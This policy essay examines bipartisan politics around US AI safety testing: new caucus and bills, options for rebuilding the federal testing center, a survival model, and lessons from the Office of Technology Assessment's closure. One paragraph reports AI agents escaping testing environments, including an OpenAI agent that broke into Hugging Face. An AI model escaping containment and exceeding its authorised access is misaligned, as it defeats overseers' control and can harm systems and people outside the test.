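On November 19, 2026, House members launched the first congressional caucus devoted to AI safety. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, thought it notable that seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulation. With the three co-chairs listed in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), the total is eight Republicans out of 29. Republicans are still badly underrepresented, since they hold about half the seats in the House. Co-chair Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, believes that AI "should not be a partisan issue."

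The main bills on advanced AI also have sponsors from both parties.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Department responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R), Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Commerce, according to Trahan |
| S. 2938 | Sen. Josh Hawley (R), Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | Set up a program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy |
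| "Kill switch" bill | Rep. Ted Lieu (D), Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make developers give humans a way to shut down powerful models | Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown |
| Senate draft | Sen. John Thune (R), Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D) | Build on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability; details not public in September | Not public in September |

The bills would give the work to three different departments, so a lawmaker could vote for testing models without supporting the existing center. Trahan wants Commerce, the center's parent department, to keep responsibility so that the public can see the work, rather than have it "buried inside the national security apparatus." Hawley and Blumenthal would start a separate program at the Energy Department. There is no sign that they chose Energy to avoid people associated with Biden's institute, and its nuclear weapons laboratories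 already have relevant experts and computers. But their bill could leave the center's former evaluators with a smaller role in federal testing than they had before.

A bill with sponsors from both parties won't necessarily get votes from both. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the Frontier Act as a plan for audits and transparency reports. When its sponsors released an earlier draft in June, one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some Democrats also dislike it because it would override state laws. The disagreement over state laws is partly within each party, since nearly every Republican senator voted in 2025 to remove a moratorium on them.

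Ted Cruz's position has also changed. He killed the bill to authorize the AI Safety Institute in 2024, but by September 2026 he was working on the Thune–Klobuchar draft of federal AI rules and asking whether the parties could agree. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Reuters reported that month that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block the release of unsafe models. That would go far beyond anything the institute could do under Biden.

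Democrats won the House and Senate in the November midterms and will control both chambers from January 2027, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as its chair. In October she published an AI safety framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

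The new Democratic majority will still need Republicans, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats therefore have a practical reason to keep Republican sponsors like Hawley and Moran. But they will also have reason to criticize Trump over AI, since 67% of adults disapprove of how he has handled it. Even justified hearings on why the center stopped publishing its research could make the center look like a Democratic cause.

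### What the departures could have added

Republican leaders turned against Biden's AI policy before his officials left. In July 2024, the party adopted a platform that promised to repeal his executive order, which Republicans accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. That same month, Cruz wrote his letters about donors paying for government staff. Trump revoked the order as soon as he took office, while Elizabeth Kelly was still running the institute. The 2025 departures cannot have caused this opposition, or the gap over government expertise that Jacobson and colleagues found in 2021.

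The departures came too late to start the disagreement between the parties, but they could still have made it worse. If they had done so on a large scale, Republicans should have become more hostile after early 2025. Instead, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell by nine points.

Pew's survey is a weak test of the departures' effect, though. Its interviews ended on February 23, 2026, six days before David Sacks wrote his widely read post about Biden's AI staffers joining Anthropic. The change of president would also have raised Republicans' confidence and could have hidden some harm from the departures. Democrats moved by 20 points when their party lost the White House, while Republicans moved by nine when theirs won it. Republicans tend to trust regulation less whoever is president, which explains that difference at least as well as the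 departures do.

Events after Sacks' post are better evidence. Three months later, Trump asked developers to submit their models for federal review, and 64% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted a formal process for it. The White House had just spent a year complaining about Biden officials at Anthropic, but evidently neither it nor most Republican voters had come to see testing models as a Democratic idea. Support might have been higher without the departures, but a large effect is unlikely.

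The experiments on trust also suggest a small effect. A single evaluator's job move might lower the center's credibility by 1% to 5% among Republicans who heard about it. If one Republican in ten heard, the average loss across all Republicans would be 0.1% to 0.5%. Even if half heard, it would be at most 2.5%, which a poll with a margin of error of three or four points could easily miss. A series of prominent moves could do more damage, but the changes in Pew's figures are much larger than these estimates and followed a change of president.

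Security incidents have also given politicians new reasons to support AI testing. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three escapes by its own models. The founders of the House caucus cited these incidents, not the views of any former official. The incidents make the departures' effect harder to measure, because Republican support could have risen in response to the incidents even if former officials had damaged the field's reputation.

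Polls of the public also miss some of the damage, because the few dozen people in the White House, the Commerce Department and Congress who decide who works at the center follow career moves that voters never hear about. The White House complaints about Anthropic's hires suggest that the departures did most of their harm among these officials, who became warier of particular people and one company but still wanted the models tested.

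## Fast rehiring against lasting restoration

A president who takes office in January 2029 and wants to restore the federal testing center could rehire the people Democrats already know and have it working within months. Recruiting a staff that Republicans would be willing to keep would take longer, but it would make the center more likely to survive the next change of power.

### A simple model of the trade-off

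The numbers in this model are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a friendly president serves one four-year term and an unfriendly president serves the next. Let d be the delay in years before the rebuilt center works properly, and let s be the chance that it survives the change of power. The expected years of working capacity over both terms are:

(4 − d) + 4s

A fast rebuild with a partisan staff might take half a year and have a 20% chance of surviving into the next four-year term. Over two terms, that gives an expected 3.5 + 0.8 = 4.3 years of operation. A slower rebuild with support from both parties might take two years and have a 70% chance of surviving, which gives 2 + 2.8 = 4.8 years.

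The slower rebuild loses 1.5 years at the start. To come out ahead over a four-year term, it has to raise the chance of survival by more than 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. In this example it raises the chance by 0.5 and gains half a year overall, but modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Fast partisan rebuild | Slower bipartisan rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.3 years | 4.8 years |
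| Years in the second term count half as much | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Years in the second term count twice as much | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Bipartisan staffing raises the chance of survival only from 20% to 25% | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| The friendly party has a 70% chance of winning a second term | 6.5 | 5.6 |

The two routes tie when a year in the second term is worth three-quarters of a year in the first. A steady decline of about 6% a year in the value of a working year would be enough for a tie.

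The last row matters because the original example assumes that the friendly party loses the next election. The White House changed parties in ten elections from 1952 to 2020, and the new party won again four years later in seven of those cases. It lost in the last two, after Trump's win in 2016 and Biden's in 2020. A hostile administration would still come eventually, but a center that had eight years to show results might have more defenders by then.

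The values of s, the share of capacity that survives, are the hardest to judge. Biden's AI Safety Institute looked Democratic to many people in Washington, yet most of its staff and its agreements with developers survived Trump's return, though it has since lost influence. An s of 0.2 therefore looks low for a partisan-looking office. At 0.4, the fast rebuild would give 5.1 years, more than the lasting restoration. But half a year may be too short for a rebuild. The original institute took ten months from its announcement to its first agreements with developers, although it started from nothing.

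The chance of survival depends not only on where former officials work but also on who directs the center, whether Congress funds it and whether its tests prove useful. If s would rise by 0.05 were all the former evaluators to avoid partisan employers, the gain would be 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If avoiding those employers also scattered the team and delayed the rebuild by three months, the center would lose more time than it gained.

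A president could combine the two approaches by rehiring evaluators within months while looking for a director whom Republican senators would defend. If that kept the delay at half a year and raised the chance of survival to 50%, the result would be 5.5 years, better than either approach alone. This is plausible because outsiders know the director's name but seldom the evaluators'.

### If AI advances before 2029

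The weight that later years deserve depends partly on how fast AI improves. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced models.

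The forecast's central estimates range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, depending on the method, all before the next president takes office. If the forecast is right, the center's most important work may come in 2027 and 2028, before either the fast or the slow rebuild would begin.

An evaluator who wants to test models for the government in 2027 has to be acceptable to the Trump administration. If she wants to help Congress write a testing law, she will need to persuade Republicans as well as the new Democratic majority. In the model, a reputation for working with both parties is slow to help, but under these conditions it would be the fastest way back. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, also urged the country to start rebuilding the government's expertise now.

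The forecast's implications for the years after 2029 are less clear. If the main danger is a single transition, in which AI takes over its own development and companies make choices that nobody can reverse, speed matters more, because a center that lasts until 2035 may do so too late to help. But if powerful AI needs oversight for as long as it exists, durability matters more, because models would be far more capable in 2033 and closing the center then could be worse than not having one today.

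Suppose that years in the second term are worth only a quarter as much if the forecast of a single transition is right, and keep their full value if it is wrong. The fast rebuild is then the better choice for anyone who gives the forecast more than roughly a one-in-three chance, because the average value of a later year falls below the break-even point of three-quarters of its full value.

The forecast has moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's central estimate for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later, they and their colleagues shortened them sharply, mainly because the testing nonprofit METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast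 as its historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI itself. Even in their most aggressive model, that pace had less than a 4% chance for November.

All three updates moved the forecast toward earlier dates, so the fact that it changes isn't a good reason to ignore it. But an evaluator choosing a job for the next several years shouldn't plan around a single date. If a job lets her do useful testing now, a short timeline is a good reason to take it, even if it makes her somewhat harder to appoint in 2029.

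### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a test case for how well a bipartisan design protects a technical office. Congress created it in 1972 to give legislators scientific advice. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) reports that they wanted a source independent of the executive branch. The OTA's board had six Democrats and six Republicans, and its reports set out options without recommending one. In 1995, after winning both chambers of Congress for the first time in four decades, Republicans stopped funding it.

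OTA's early hiring is the clearest example in its history of the risk of filling a new office with political allies. Some Republicans had distrusted OTA for years, and The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* traces part of that distrust to board members placing their own aides on the early staff. In 1977 a Republican board member resigned, complaining that Democratic Senator Edward Kennedy had turned OTA into a "one-man operation." A new director soon ended these placements, but some Republicans still remembered them in 1995.

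The sharpest dispute was over missile defense. In three studies published between 1984 and 1988, OTA doubted whether President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles could work. Republicans resented the studies, and Senator Jesse Helms called the work "pernicious and distorted," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A few former staff members later told The New Atlantis that 80% to 90% of their colleagues had been Democrats.

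But distrust doesn't explain why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Republicans controlled the Senate when the first two missile-defense studies came out, and OTA continued for another decade. The new Republican majority in 1995 had promised to cut spending and wanted to show it would start with Congress itself. Closing OTA saved only about $22 million a year, but it let Republicans say they had eliminated a whole agency.

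Republicans' main public argument for closing OTA was that other bodies did the same work. Democratic Senator Jim Sasser had raised the same concern in 1979, so the argument was neither new nor only Republican. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House spending bill, praised OTA's professionals while proposing to close it. Public statements probably understate the partisan motive, though. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans thought OTA was too liberal but seldom said so openly.

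OTA also had too few supporters. Only its board and senior committee members could ask for a study, so most new members of Congress had never used it. Its former director, John Gibbons, told Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Robert Filner, a Democratic congressman and former professor of the history of science, also thought it lacked political support, according to CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. Amo Houghton, a Republican, led the unsuccessful effort to save it.

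Partisan suspicion therefore made OTA an easy choice for Republicans already looking for cuts. The case also suggests that a 70% chance of survival may be too high for an office whose only protection is neutrality. At 50%, the slower rebuild in the model would give four years of capacity, less than the fast one. A testing center needs members of both parties who have used its results and would miss them.

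#### Why nobody brought it back

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so reviving it mainly required money. Every attempt up to 2020 failed. In 2016 the House voted 223 to 179 against an amendment that would have provided $2.5 million. In 2019 the House, by then under Democratic control, approved $6 million, but the final spending law did not include it. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) describes lawmakers trying again every couple of years.

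The New Atlantis argued that the most important reason Republicans opposed reviving OTA was their belief that it had been biased, ahead of cost and reluctance to admit a mistake. But Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010 and did not revive it either. In 2007, a Senate committee decided that Congress could not afford a separate office and supported a smaller program at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's nonpartisan auditor. That program later became an argument against restoring OTA. The National Academy of Public Administration did not evaluate a revival in its 2019 review of Congress's scientific advice because Congress had spent years building up GAO.

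A friendly majority does not guarantee quick rehiring, and the AI testing center might not be restaffed quickly either. If the Energy Department or private auditors have taken over its tests by 2029, a Democratic president may see little need to rebuild the center in the Commerce Department.

Congress did revive another body it had defunded in 1995, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends improvements to agencies' procedures. It reopened in 2009 with $1.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had been closed for 14 years, even though it was small and cheap and its subject rarely attracts partisan attention.

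#### What replaced part of the work

OTA produced about 750 reports and papers in two decades, while GAO published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to April 2020. In 2019, GAO created a larger science and technology team, which started with 49 people and had plans for up to 140. Dodaro (2025), then head of GAO, told senators that the team had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in a year.

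GAO has also faced opposition from Republicans. In June 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 to cut its budget by nearly half, according to Exchange Monitor's *House panel backs GAO budget cut*. Dodaro warned that the cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs and reverse the effort to build scientific expertise, MeriTalk reported. Congress apparently did not enact the cut. GAO requested $860 million for 2027, which it said was 5.9% more than it had received for 2026. That implies a 2026 budget of about $812 million, almost the same as the year before. In April 2026 a House subcommittee approved another cut, of $200 million, according to POGO's *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*.

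GAO's science team may have been safer than OTA because it belongs to a large organization that many members of Congress use. According to Dodaro, Congress requires or requests 95% of GAO's work. The AI testing center has some of the same protection because it is part of NIST, whose standards matter to many industries. The center could lose that protection if the White House takes over its senior staff.

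#### Where the comparison fails

OTA's closure provides little evidence about whether a departing official's next job makes an office look partisan. Most of its staff left because it was closing, so their later jobs cannot have caused the closure.

Gibbons is a partial exception. After 14 years as OTA's director, he became President Clinton's science adviser in 1993 and took several senior staff with him. The science writer Daniel Greenberg thought this reinforced the impression that OTA was close to the Democrats, although Gibbons called his account "totally indefensible." The move may have made Republicans more suspicious, but their main complaints predated it.

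Congress was both OTA's client and its source of money, and could close the office with one spending bill. The testing center needs money from Congress too, but it also depends on the president, who can replace its director or ignore its findings, and on AI companies that give it access voluntarily. A law authorizing the center would protect it against some of these risks, but Congress could still close it by cutting off its money, as it did with OTA.

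### Advice for people leaving government

An evaluator who takes a job that protects the testing center's reputation can lose income or skills, and the center cannot compensate her. Senior people should therefore accept more of this sacrifice than junior ones, because their moves attract attention. Even for senior people, the benefit to the center may be small. If a former director's partisan job lowered the center's chance of survival by two percentage points, the loss under the model would be about a month of capacity. For a junior evaluator whose move nobody notices, the loss would be close to zero.

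Staying out of political campaigns is the easiest advice for a career evaluator to follow. Campaign work is a much stronger sign of party affiliation than a job at a think tank. The evaluator would give up a good way to meet people who later run a transition team, but her former colleagues can still recommend her. The advice makes little sense for a political appointee, whose party everyone knows and whose next government job may come through a campaign. A former director of the center should be more careful than other appointees and avoid recruiting old colleagues into a campaign.

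A university suits academics on loan to government, who have a post to return to, and policy staff with a record of publications. A job there also creates few legal obstacles to rejoining government. But an evaluator who spends two years without access to unreleased models may return with outdated skills, even if their reputation is excellent. The faster AI improves, the more outdated those skills become, so the usual advice to choose a university is weakest for evaluators.

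Nonpartisan bodies that serve the government are also worth considering. By one count, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, hired about fifty former OTA staff. GAO's science team could suit an evaluator who writes well and wants to work for both parties. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) still lists science and technology among the agency's priorities, but it would support 10.2% fewer staff than GAO had at the end of fiscal 2024, so there may not be many openings.

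Former colleagues could also join several different employers, so that one employer's quarrels wouldn't affect them all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each employer has a 30% chance of becoming unacceptable to the next administration. If ten evaluators all join one company, there is a 30% chance that none of them can return. If they split among five employers whose risks are independent, that chance falls to about 0.2%. The average loss is three people either way, but a center can cope with losing three much better than with losing all ten.

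Departing officials who spread out across several employers lose their shared tools and the habit of working together, and they can spread out only if enough employers have suitable jobs. This option suits experienced evaluators with several offers, and teams whose members can work separately. It is poor advice for someone who has only one offer and needs the income.

Keeping the team together would save time when the center restarts, and it suits specialists in biological or cyber testing, who may depend on each other's knowledge. The best employer for such a team would probably be a nonprofit with several donors, at least some of them outside effective altruism. But the whole team would share the nonprofit's reputation, and the nonprofit's funding might not last.

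A team may not stay intact for long. If a dozen evaluators left together in early 2025 and a fifth of those remaining quit each year, only about five would still be there in January 2029. A group of the same size that left at the end of 2026 would still have about eight by then. Some former OTA staff founded a private institute to continue its work, but it did not last long, according to The New Atlantis. Others kept in touch through an email list and annual picnics, and campaigned unsuccessfully for the office's revival. Keeping a team together is therefore more attractive when its members expect to return within about two years than when they have to wait for an unknown future government.

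Evaluators can get part of the benefit without sharing an employer. They could publish their testing methods, work on joint projects when their employers allow it, and keep a current list of who is willing to return. For career officials, that list should include when each person's reinstatement eligibility expires.
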